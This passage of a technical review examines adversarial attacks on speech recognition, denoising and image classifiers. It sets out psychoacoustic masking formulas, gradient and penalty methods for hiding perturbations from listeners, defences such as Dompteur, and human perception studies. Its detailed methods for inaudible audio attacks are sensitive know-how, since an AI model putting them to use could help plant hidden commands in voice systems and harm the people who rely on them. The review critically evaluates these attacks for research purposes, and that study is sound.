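$$T(b) = L - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_m + \begin{cases} 27\,(b-b_m) & \text{if } b \le b_m,\\ \big(-27 + 0.37\max(L-40,\,0)\big)(b-b_m) & \text{if } b > b_m. \end{cases}$$

The recipe also needs the threshold in quiet, the weakest level that people can hear in silence. With $F$ as the frequency in kilohertz, it is approximately

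$$Q = 3.64\,F^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6(F-3.3)^2} + 0.001\,F^4,$$

which is lowest near 3,300 Hz, at about −5 dB. Finally, the recipe adds up the thresholds as powers, with one term for each masker $j$:

$$\theta = 10\log_{10}\Big(10^{Q/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\Big).$$

Two maskers that can each hide a 40 dB sound on their own can hide a 43 dB sound together. The table shows the results of the formulas for a single masker at 1,000 Hz.

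| Frequency of the added sound | Threshold with a 60 dB masker | Threshold with an 80 dB masker |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 25 dB | 45 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 52 dB | 72 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 32 dB | 59 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 13 dB | 47 dB |

The 60 dB masker hides a sound at its own frequency that is only 8 dB quieter, but a sound at 1,350 Hz has to be 47 dB quieter to be hidden. A single limit such as −32 dB is therefore too strict in some parts of a recording and too loose in others.

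The recipe has no separate step for masking over time. It treats everything within a 128-millisecond window as simultaneous, so it can count a perturbation as hidden by a loud word that starts well after it. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues attacked speech denoisers using 32-millisecond windows and modelled masking over time explicitly, with masking fading to nothing within 100 milliseconds after a sound and within 20 milliseconds before it. In a test on one recording without masking over time, they had to loosen the frequency thresholds by 3.6 dB to get a similarly strong attack.

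### Hiding a perturbation in one recording

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used masking to hide a chosen sentence from listeners while the transcription system Kaldi wrote it down. They scaled the gradient according to how much room remained below the threshold. Let $H(t,k)$ be the threshold at time $t$ and frequency step $k$, and $D(t,k)$ the level of the change made so far. The remaining room is

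$$\Phi(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of decibels by which the change may exceed the threshold. They set negative values to zero, rescaled the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiplied the gradient by the result. The search therefore puts most of the change where there is room and stops adding to it where there is none. They also multiplied the gradient by a rescaled copy of the threshold itself, which further favours places with strong masking.

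The constraint made the attack much harder. Without it, only 1.4% of the words in Kaldi's transcripts differed from the attacker's sentence. With $\lambda = 20$, the error rose to 64%, and better timing for the hidden words lowered it to 36%. With $\lambda = 0$, the error was above 100% even with better timing, because Kaldi produced more wrong words than the attacker's sentence contained.

The attack failed less often with more iterations. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000, it failed on 2 of 100 speech recordings with $\lambda = 40$ and on at most 9 of 100 recordings in any setting they tried. The success rate of up to 98% in their abstract matches the speech result for $\lambda = 40$. That setting lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by up to 40 dB, so the hearing model may predict that people can hear it.

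Qin and colleagues instead added a penalty to the quantity they minimised:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{net}} + \alpha\,\ell_\theta, \qquad \ell_\theta = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor + 1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\big(\bar p_v(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{net}}$ is small when the system outputs the attacker's sentence, $N$ is the window length in samples, $\bar p_v(k)$ is the level of the perturbation on the scale used for the recording, and $\theta_x(k)$ is the recording's masking threshold. Perturbation components below the threshold add nothing to the penalty.

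The search first finds a small perturbation that works, ignoring masking, because a large one is hard to push below the threshold. It then removes the limit on the largest sample and turns on the penalty. $\alpha$ rises by 20% every 20 steps if the attack is working and falls by 20% every 50 steps if it is failing. The method produced the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings that Qin and colleagues tried. Its perturbations can be louder than the customary limit, provided the speech masks them.

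A penalty can still leave some components above the threshold. Schwarzer and colleagues enforced the threshold by reducing any component that exceeded it after each step. For example, they halved the amplitude of a component 6 dB above the threshold.

### Why a universal perturbation is harder to hide

The threshold $\theta_x$ depends on the clip $x$, and a universal perturbation has to work without knowing $x$. To stay hidden in every one of $n$ training clips, it has to stay below the lowest of their thresholds at each moment and frequency:

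$$\theta_{\text{all}}(t,k) = \min_{i=1,\dots,n}\,\theta_{x_i}(t,k).$$

This minimum drops quickly as the number of clips grows. Suppose that at one moment and frequency, nine clips in ten could hide a sound of 40 dB. If the clips are independent, the chance that all of 100 clips could hide it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. At almost every moment and frequency, at least one speaker is pausing or making a sound with little energy at that frequency, which leaves little more than background noise to mask the perturbation.

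Schwarzer and colleagues tried this minimum on denoisers under conditions that favoured the attacker, with the same background noise and room for every clip. The perturbations only slightly worsened the denoisers' output. The researchers think this is probably because background noise alone masks too little to hide an effective perturbation.

A perturbation made for a single class of speech command might be easier to mask than one made for all classes. Most clips of "yes" end with a hiss that could mask high frequencies at roughly the same point in each clip. Clips of "yes", "no" and "stop" have much less in common with each other, and clips in the "silence" class contain no speech. In a live attack, the perturbation also has to start at the right time for the hiss to mask it.

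Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, published in January, used a penalty for a universal perturbation instead of the strict minimum. (This Sun is not the one who defended image networks against universal perturbations.) A single sound has to spoil the transcript of whatever someone says and make a second system identify the speaker as a chosen person. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{psy}} = \sum_{t,f}\max\big(0,\; |X_v(t,f)| - T_x(t,f)\big),$$

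where $|X_v(t,f)|$ is the size of the perturbation at time $t$ and frequency $f$, and $T_x$ is the threshold for the clean clip. They trained on 500 clips, and the penalty lets the perturbation be audible in some of them if that improves the attack.

DUAP made at least half of the characters wrong in the transcripts of 60% to 84% of clips on three commercial services. But the perturbation was hardly hidden. Its signal-to-noise ratio averaged −7 dB, meaning it had about five times the power of the speech.

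Sun and colleagues did not test DUAP on listeners. A program called NISQA predicted their mean opinion score of 1.63 out of 5. It also gave a competing attack 0.85 on a scale that starts at 1, so its predictions for such noisy recordings may not be reliable.

The masking penalty also made almost no difference. Removing it changed the signal-to-noise ratio from −6.96 dB to −7.04 dB and the predicted quality score from 1.632 to 1.625. A heavier penalty improved the predicted quality but made the attack much less successful against transcription. The paper's measurements suggest that the perturbation is audible, although the paper describes it as imperceptible.

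Attacks on speech command classifiers may need much less noise. The Basque perturbations were tens of decibels quieter than most of the commands they caused to be misclassified, so an attack with a masking penalty would start from a much smaller perturbation.

### What people heard

Schönherr and colleagues first checked whether people understood the hidden sentences. Twenty-two people listened through headphones in a soundproof room and typed what they heard. They got 12.6% of the words wrong in both the original and the altered recordings, and nobody recognised a hidden sentence. This test could not show whether the listeners heard any noise.

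In a separate MUSHRA test of sound quality, Schönherr and colleagues kept ratings from 27 people. Recordings made with masking scored significantly higher than those made without it, but usually lower than the originals. For one recording of birdsong, the masked versions often scored about as high as the original. Schönherr and colleagues advise attackers to choose music or birdsong where they can, because the added sound doesn't have to overcome existing speech, but an attack on a spoken command has to start from speech.

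Qin and colleagues tested two kinds of perturbation on people they recruited online. One kind worked only when the recording went straight into the transcription system. The other was meant to survive echoes in a room.

| Recording | Heard noise in a single clip | Picked out the original from two clips | Called the two clips different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, direct test | 19% | 50% by guessing | 15% |
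| Direct attack by Carlini and Wagner, no masking | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| Direct attack with masking | 23% | 66% | 24% |
| Clean, room test | 6% | 50% by guessing | not reported |
| Room attack, no masking | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Room attack with masking | 83% | 89% | 71% |

Masking hid the direct attack's perturbation well when people heard one clip at a time. They reported noise in altered clips about as often as in clean ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Corrected for false alarms, the detection rate was about 5%, compared with 58% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But when people could compare the altered clip with the original, they picked out the original often enough to suggest that they heard a difference in about a third of trials.

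For the room attack, 83% heard noise despite the masking, while 6% heard noise in the clean clips. That 6% is lower than the figure for clean clips in the direct test, probably because clean clips sounded better next to such noisy ones.

In simulated rooms, the masked direct attack, whose perturbations people could hardly hear, never produced the chosen sentence, while the masked room attack did so about half of the time. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their room attack did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

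Schwarzer and colleagues lowered all their thresholds because people had heard perturbations in earlier masking attacks. For their ABX test, they kept the perturbation at least 16 dB below the level that the hearing model allowed. Listeners scored 59%, which was not significantly better than guessing, but the one-sided 95% interval starts at 47.8% and has no upper limit, so the test can't rule out that people often heard the perturbation. At face value, 59% means they heard it in about 18% of trials.

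Schwarzer and colleagues also listened to versions with different margins. They could still hear crackling at 8 dB below the model's threshold, but it disappeared when they tightened the limit. The calculated threshold therefore does not reliably separate audible from inaudible sounds.

This may be because the recipe checks each frequency step separately, while the ear combines sounds within a band. With windows of 2,048 samples, about 20 steps fit into one Bark near 1,000 Hz. If ten neighbouring components of equal strength are each just below the threshold, together they have ten times the power of one, or 10 dB more.

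### Taking away what people cannot hear

A defender can use the same model of hearing to remove sounds that people wouldn't notice. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues built such a filter into *Dompteur*. The filter deletes every component of the input below the masking threshold plus a margin of $\Phi$ decibels, and another filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers then retrained Kaldi on the filtered recordings so that it would learn to transcribe speech without the deleted sounds.

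The filter reduced accuracy slightly. Kaldi got 5.9% of words wrong without it, 6.1% with a margin of zero and 7.8% with a margin of 14 dB.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and could compute gradients through it. The attacker tried to insert the same sentence into 50 speech recordings. The signal-to-noise ratios below are averages over short segments of the successful attacks. A lower ratio means more noise.

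| System | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that attackers had to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, but this figure compares the unprotected system with the 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded. The 6 dB margin gives better evidence because 46 attacks succeeded there, and they needed about 13 dB more noise. With no margin, the increase was only about 5 dB, another sign that the calculated threshold is not a sharp boundary.

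In a MUSHRA test, 355 people recruited online rated six versions of each of six recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that people could easily tell attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi. Which version people heard accounted for about 77% of the variation in their ratings. This number overstates the effect of the attacks alone, because the six versions included the untouched original and a deliberately noisy one.

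A similar filter could be useful for speech command classifiers, though Eisenhofer and colleagues tested only transcription. It should have the most effect in loud clips, where people often can't hear the perturbation. In quiet clips, much of a universal perturbation is audible, so the filter would leave that part in place.

### Can a computed score replace listeners?

A perturbation can be scored by how far it exceeds the masking threshold. Unlike the decibel measures, this score accounts for frequency and can detect a perturbation that is left unmasked by a pause in the speech.

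A model of masking could distinguish between perturbations that have the same level relative to the background noise. In the invented clip from the discussion of loudness, the perturbation is 9.5 dB below the noise. According to Qin and colleagues' formulas, a masker below 4,000 Hz hides sounds at its own frequency if they are about 6 to 11 dB quieter. If the perturbation had the same spectrum as the background noise, it would be close to the masking threshold. If it were concentrated at frequencies where the background is weak, it could be far above the threshold, even though it was still 9.5 dB below the background overall.

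But a score based on a hearing model does not necessarily match people's judgements. In their September 2025 study of altered music, Liu and colleagues also tested PEMO-Q, which predicts sound quality from a model of hearing. The correlations below show how closely scores matched the 200 listeners' choices between two altered versions.

| Measure | Rank correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.26 |
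| Three measures designed for speech | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| PEMO-Q | 0.31 |
| Difference between the two spectra | 0.32 |
| Best existing measure, using a network trained on music | 0.44 |
| Same network with a simple trained addition | 0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues' full model | 0.65 |

PEMO-Q did little better than the signal-to-noise ratio and no better than a simple comparison of spectra. Liu and colleagues' model did much better, but its correlation with listeners' scores was still only 0.65. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the model would put two randomly chosen clips in the same order as the listeners about 73% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best existing measure and 50% for guessing.

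Liu and colleagues trained the model to produce similar descriptions of a recording and its altered version, not to predict the listeners' answers. They used the correlation with those answers to decide when to stop training. During training, the model also received details of each alteration, such as the size of a change in pitch. A real attack comes without such details, and it may not resemble any of the six kinds of alteration in the study.

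An attacker could also design a perturbation to fool the measure. Schwarzer and colleagues had this problem when they used neural networks that rate speech quality and intelligibility as targets for their attacks on denoisers. The attacks made the denoisers produce sounds that fooled the rating networks, instead of speech that people couldn't understand. A learned measure of audibility could fail in the same way if attackers used it as a limit while computing a perturbation.

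The music results may not apply to speech commands for other reasons as well. Liu and colleagues used ten-second clips of music, which usually fills most of the time and frequency range and so offers many places to hide a sound. Schönherr and colleagues found that their perturbations exceeded the masking threshold by less in music than in speech. A one-second command can be half background noise, and whether people notice the attack may depend on a faint hiss in a pause, which a measure averaged over the whole clip could miss.

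The listeners also judged only which of two altered songs sounded more like the original, which doesn't show whether either change was audible. Both perturbations could be inaudible, or both could be audible, with one slightly less obvious. The three measures designed for speech did poorly on music, and a measure built for music could do just as badly on a recording of someone saying "stop" into a laptop.

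## How altered images are tested on people

Researchers who attack image classifiers also want changes that people won't notice. They usually limit the size of the change with an Lp norm and assume that anything within the limit is invisible. Experiments on people, often with hundreds of participants, show that this assumption is unreliable.

### Limits on the size of the change

A digital photograph stores three brightness values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. Attacks most often limit changes to the image with the L∞ norm, which caps the change to any single value. A typical cap is 8 steps (written as 8/255), or about 3% of the range. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a cap of 10 for their universal image perturbations. Other attacks limit the L2 norm, or the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change.

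*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that norms are convenient to program and to study mathematically. L∞ was originally chosen because digital devices round brightness values, so a small enough change disappears. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

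The rounding argument works only for changes smaller than one step. The famous perturbation that made a network label a panda as a gibbon was that small, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that an ordinary image file can't store it. A change of 8 steps can be stored in the file and shown on the screen.

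L∞ has one advantage over the other norms. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1, and found a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 3.21. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.3 would give an L2 distance of 8.4, although people could still read it as a 7. The L2 norm thus ranks the 9 as closer to the original 7 than the noisy 7. The L∞ norm correctly ranks the noisy 7 as closer, with a distance of 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9.

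### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small norm of the difference between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

Pixel changes don't have to be small for two images to look alike. A photograph looks much the same after a slight shift or rotation, although nearly every pixel changes. In two example images with 3,072 brightness values each, a shift and rotation changed at least 3,010 of the values, and the largest change was at least 87% of the full range. A network then labelled a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. An attacker can therefore go far beyond the usual limits on pixel changes without changing what people see.

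To show that a small norm isn't sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people in the United States to label small images. Each person saw 25 images and chose from ten labels. One group saw originals, another saw ordinary adversarial images, and a third saw images that were about as close to the originals by the same norm but were designed to mislead people as well as the network.

| Norm | Typical or fixed size of the change | Originals | Ordinary attack | Attack on people too |
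|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% correct | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 0.1, or about 25 steps | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 study used handwritten digits. A team member edited them by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, until they looked like other digits. 3% of answers gave the original digit, fewer than the 10% expected from guessing, because a few strokes can turn one digit into another. The other two studies used small photographs. The researchers searched for misleading versions of them by lowering a standard score of structural similarity while holding the norm fixed.

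The photograph results don't show that people would mislabel images at the usual limit of 8 steps, because both limits tested were roughly three times looser. One was 25 steps, at which even the ordinary attack made people less accurate. The other was an L2 change of 6, which moves each brightness value by about 28 steps if spread evenly. Sharif and colleagues argue that a norm can permit images that look very different. They don't claim that earlier adversarial images were visible, and they acknowledge that lower limits might be sufficient.

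Like the recognition tests for sound, this test couldn't show whether people noticed the changes. Sharif and colleagues recommend that future work include studies with people rather than rely only on formulas. Researchers still study norm-limited attacks, as in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which cites their paper.

### Distances that follow human vision

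Alternatively, researchers can compare how a neural network responds to the two images. The best-known measure that does this is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used LPIPS to limit how much an attack could change an image, then checked the measure against people's judgements.

The program runs both images through an image classifier and records the responses of each layer. At every position in layer $l$, it scales the responses so that together they have length 1. Writing the scaled responses as $\hat g_l$, and the layer's width and height as $w_l$ and $h_l$, it combines them into one long list:

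$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Dividing by the square root of the layer's size keeps large layers from dominating. The original version of LPIPS also multiplies the responses by weights learned from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these out because the measure works well without them.

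In one test, participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk made about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of images. They saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same or different. Some control pairs contained identical images, and participants called 4.1% of these different.

The table shows how often people called the altered image different from the original. The last two attacks search directly for images that fool the classifier while staying within an LPIPS limit.

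| Attack and its three limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: 2, 4 and 8 steps | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2: 600, 1,200 and 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Small spatial distortions | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Changes of colour | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS, step-by-step search: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS, search with a penalty: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People noticed the change in about 36% of pairs at the usual limit of 8 steps, 7% at 4 steps and 3% at 2 steps, after correction for false alarms. So a limit of 8 steps doesn't make a change invisible, even when people see each image for only a second and can't look back. The percentages might differ for other classifiers, because Laidlaw and colleagues attacked classifiers trained to resist each attack.

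Across the attacks and limits, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of pairs people called "different". But this correlation uses averages over many images, so it can be high even if LPIPS does poorly on single images. Visibility also varied between attacks at the same LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of pairs different for one attack and 27% for the other.

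The more visible of those two attacks was also the stronger, cutting the accuracy of the most resistant classifier to 2.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as imperceptible, but their results suggest that people noticed the change in about a quarter of the pairs.

LPIPS is still useful for building defences. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on images altered within an LPIPS limit, then tested it against five other kinds of attack. It withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the better of two classifiers trained on images altered within a norm limit.

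### Whether the change affects what people see

While Laidlaw and colleagues asked whether people could see a change to an image, Elsayed and colleagues asked whether a change could make people mistake what the image shows. They altered photographs so that ten networks would confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. To make the attack more likely to work on people, they put a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye in front of the networks.

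The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that stopped them from processing it further. They then chose between two labels. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 steps, four times the usual limit, and intended them to be noticeable. They define an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake, whether or not people can see the change.

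Any strong noise could cause mistakes when an image is shown so briefly, so the experiment also included the same perturbation turned upside down. This keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upside-down version hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes with the original version than with the upside-down one, though not everyone did. In the cat and dog test, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the original.

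A second control used pictures that matched neither of the available answers. For example, participants saw an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures hard to see. The effect was clear only when people answered quickly.

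Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants in each group as the earlier paper. The two papers almost certainly describe the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The later paper gives the effect size as an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down perturbation (95% interval).

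Veerabadran and colleagues also point out that a large perturbation might cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the upside-down version covers something less important. When other participants had unlimited time, they still mislabelled 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the control pictures. Some of the original effect may therefore come from the perturbation hiding these details. Elsayed and colleagues argue that they didn't turn the pictures into real examples of the other class, because people with enough time generally still give the original label.

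### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of 2 to 16 steps with no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- Both versions came from a photograph of a cat. The researchers had altered one to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one.
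- Neither version came from a photograph of a cat. One had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People judged which looked more like a cat in some rounds and more like a truck in others.

(Other participants judged different classes, such as dogs and bottles.)

People chose the version that the networks favoured slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Averaged over all sizes of change, they chose it 53% to 55% of the time in the first experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two (95% intervals).

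Each design has a possible flaw. In the first, the perturbation might just make the cat sharper or blurrier. In the second, the perturbation was more noticeable than its flipped version, though a further control suggested that people weren't choosing the more distorted picture. In the third, people answered an odd question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. The third still gives the best evidence, because people's answers to the same pair depended on which class they were asked about, so they can't have been choosing only the clearer or noisier picture.

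In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time when the changes were 2 steps. A network that the researchers hadn't used to build the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If people and networks guess whenever the perturbation doesn't determine their choice, the formula for ABX tests implies that it determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

So even a change of 2 steps has some effect on people. The experiment detected a tiny bias by combining many choices between nearly identical images, which doesn't mean someone would notice the change in a single picture. When people labelled single pictures, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

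The pattern of a change also matters, so two changes with the same L∞ limit can affect people differently. In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations of 16 steps from a transformer and a convolutional network. When asked which looked more like the target class, they chose the transformer's perturbations about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely.

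### Guessing the machine's answer

People can also notice that an image has been altered and guess how a machine will label it, without being fooled themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In seven of them, participants knew that a machine had labelled the images and tried to guess its labels.

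The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Each of 200 people chose between the network's label and a random label from another image. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

Other experiments made the choice harder or used different attacks. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel, 91% of people still did better than chance. The figure was 89% for altered handwritten digits and 87% for photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner.

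These percentages count people who beat chance, however narrowly, so they don't show how often people agreed with the machine. In one version, participants chose from all 48 labels for each image, and 88% beat chance. A participant could do so by matching the machine on two of the 48 images, which about a quarter of people guessing at random would do. The 74% from the first experiment is a better measure of how strong the agreement was. It suggests people recognised something useful in about half of the images and guessed on the rest.

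A reply published in 2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argues that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. For example, someone may choose "bagel" for a golden blob because the other label is "pinwheel". In five new experiments that controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

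Zhou and Firestone distinguish between resembling a thing and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can resemble a dog without anyone mistaking it for one, but a classifier still has to choose a label. They also tested mostly obvious patterns and visible changes. They doubted that people could guess the machine's answer for images with tiny changes to every pixel, like the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

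### Testing attacks that have no size limit

Some newer attacks have no limit on how much each pixel changes. For example, they recolour a wall or regenerate the picture with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Without such a limit, researchers need people to judge whether the result looks untouched. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) provide a protocol and software for such studies, which they used to test six attacks on 346 people.

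Participants must first get all five images right in a colour vision test, then identify the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, they rate 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They may not see both versions of the same picture. Six further items check attention. Three have obvious damage, and three have written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more of these is excluded.

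These checks removed many people. In the first study, only 74 of the 128 people invited provided usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour vision test even though all had said they weren't colour-blind, and some of them may not have been paying attention.

SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if there is strong evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by no more than 0.2 points. Fazlija and colleagues based this margin on how much the average rating of real pictures varied in their first three studies. Their statistical model accounts for differences between participants and between pictures.

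| Attack | Method | People | Real pictures | Altered pictures | Gap | Network fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts the colours | 74 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 | 14% |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 61 | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolours regions with realistic colours | 61 | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 50 | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 50 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 8% |
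| ACA | Diffusion model | 50 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 43% |

All six attacks failed, and gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points are too large to be due to small samples. In the AdvPP and ACA studies, people also trusted the real pictures less and took longer, probably because the altered pictures were harder to spot.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the network doesn't correlate with how well it escapes notice. But there may be a trade-off. In the table, the most successful attack had the largest gap and the least successful had the smallest, and the rank correlation between success and gap is about 0.7. Six attacks are too few to be sure of either conclusion.

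Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for people. Their combined score ranked NCF as the best of the six attacks, although people found its changes the most obvious. Even the measure that agreed best with people rarely correlated above 0.3 with their ratings of individual pictures. Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It gave negative ratings to about nine in ten altered pictures from four of the attacks, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP. Using it would cost about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a study with people. It would serve only as a rough first check, though newer models may do better.

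The protocol still has weaknesses. Participants used their own screens, and their median age was 29. They had practised finding altered pictures, so they were unusually alert. All six attacks targeted a network trained to resist small changes, which may have required larger changes.

An average can also hide a few obvious failures. Suppose most altered pictures look exactly like real ones and get an average of 0.9, but one in 15 is so bad that everyone rates it −2. The overall average falls by only 0.19 points, so the attack could pass in a large enough study. None of the six attacks came close to passing, so these results don't show how subtle a change has to be to meet the standard.

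## How audio and image testing differ, and what standard an attack should meet

Image researchers have found that a limit on the size of a change is a poor guide to what people see, and audio researchers have found much the same for hearing. Several papers still treat sound as the harder case. Qin and colleagues write in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that the smallest Lp change that fools a network is invisible in an image, but that this doesn't carry over to sound. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed attacks on both in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* and concluded that images have Lp norms but audio lacks adequate measures of perception. In another survey, *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) object that audio researchers borrowed the L2 norm from image research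 although it doesn't suit the ear.

These papers compare formulas and attacks but not how researchers test people. The table below compares those tests, and its last column is an inference rather than a published finding.

| | Images | Sound | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of the limit | Steps of brightness, the same for every picture | Usually decibels relative to the clip | Mostly habit |
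| What hides a change | Busy texture | Louder sound close in pitch and time | Senses, but the principle is similar |
| Where a change shows | Flat areas, such as sky | Pauses | Senses, but the principle is similar |
| Comparison with the original | Side by side or in turn | Only in turn | Senses |
| Equipment | Screen and lighting | Headphones, volume and room noise | Some of each |

### Eyes, ears and research habits

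A cap of 8 brightness steps allows the same change in a dim photograph as in a bright one, while a limit in decibels allows less in a quiet clip than in a loud one. Either field could use the other's approach. Vadillo and Santana's search itself used a fixed limit, and an image researcher could scale the cap to each picture's contrast. But a fixed cap is somewhat less arbitrary for images than for audio, because image files usually space their brightness values so that equal steps look roughly equal, while the numbers in a sound file follow air pressure. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a sound needs about eight times the intensity to seem twice as loud.

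Texture hides small changes in a picture much as a loud sound hides a quieter one at a similar pitch. The effect works differently in vision and hearing, but how much researchers use it is a matter of habit. Several audio attacks calculate what the recording will mask, while most image attacks still allow the same change in a clear sky as in a patch of grass. Qin and colleagues similarly call Lp norms a "highly-limited" measure and urge image researchers to look for others.

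Pauses in speech are like clear sky in an image. A steady hiss, such as Nafez and colleagues' perturbations produce, continues when the speaker stops. But a viewer can study the sky for ten seconds or never look at it, while a listener can't skip a pause and hears it for only a fraction of a second.

People can view two pictures side by side, but two sounds played together would mix, so a listener has to remember one while hearing the other. Image researchers sometimes choose the same restriction, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they showed their pictures one after the other. They put a short blank between the pictures, without which a difference might have shown up as a flicker. The closest sound equivalent to leaving out the blank is a test that lets people switch instantly between two versions of a recording. Detection rates from the two fields are therefore hard to compare unless the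 tests put similar demands on memory.

Neither image nor audio studies control participants' equipment well online. Image studies can at least screen people for colour vision, as Fazlija and colleagues did. Abdullah and colleagues complain that listening studies ignore age, first language, hearing range, equipment and background noise. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of fake singing, has a more careful design. It used 20 volunteers with a background in music and 300 altered clips, half played through loudspeakers and half through headphones. The volunteers judged clips both alone and against the original, so the design can separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the question asked.

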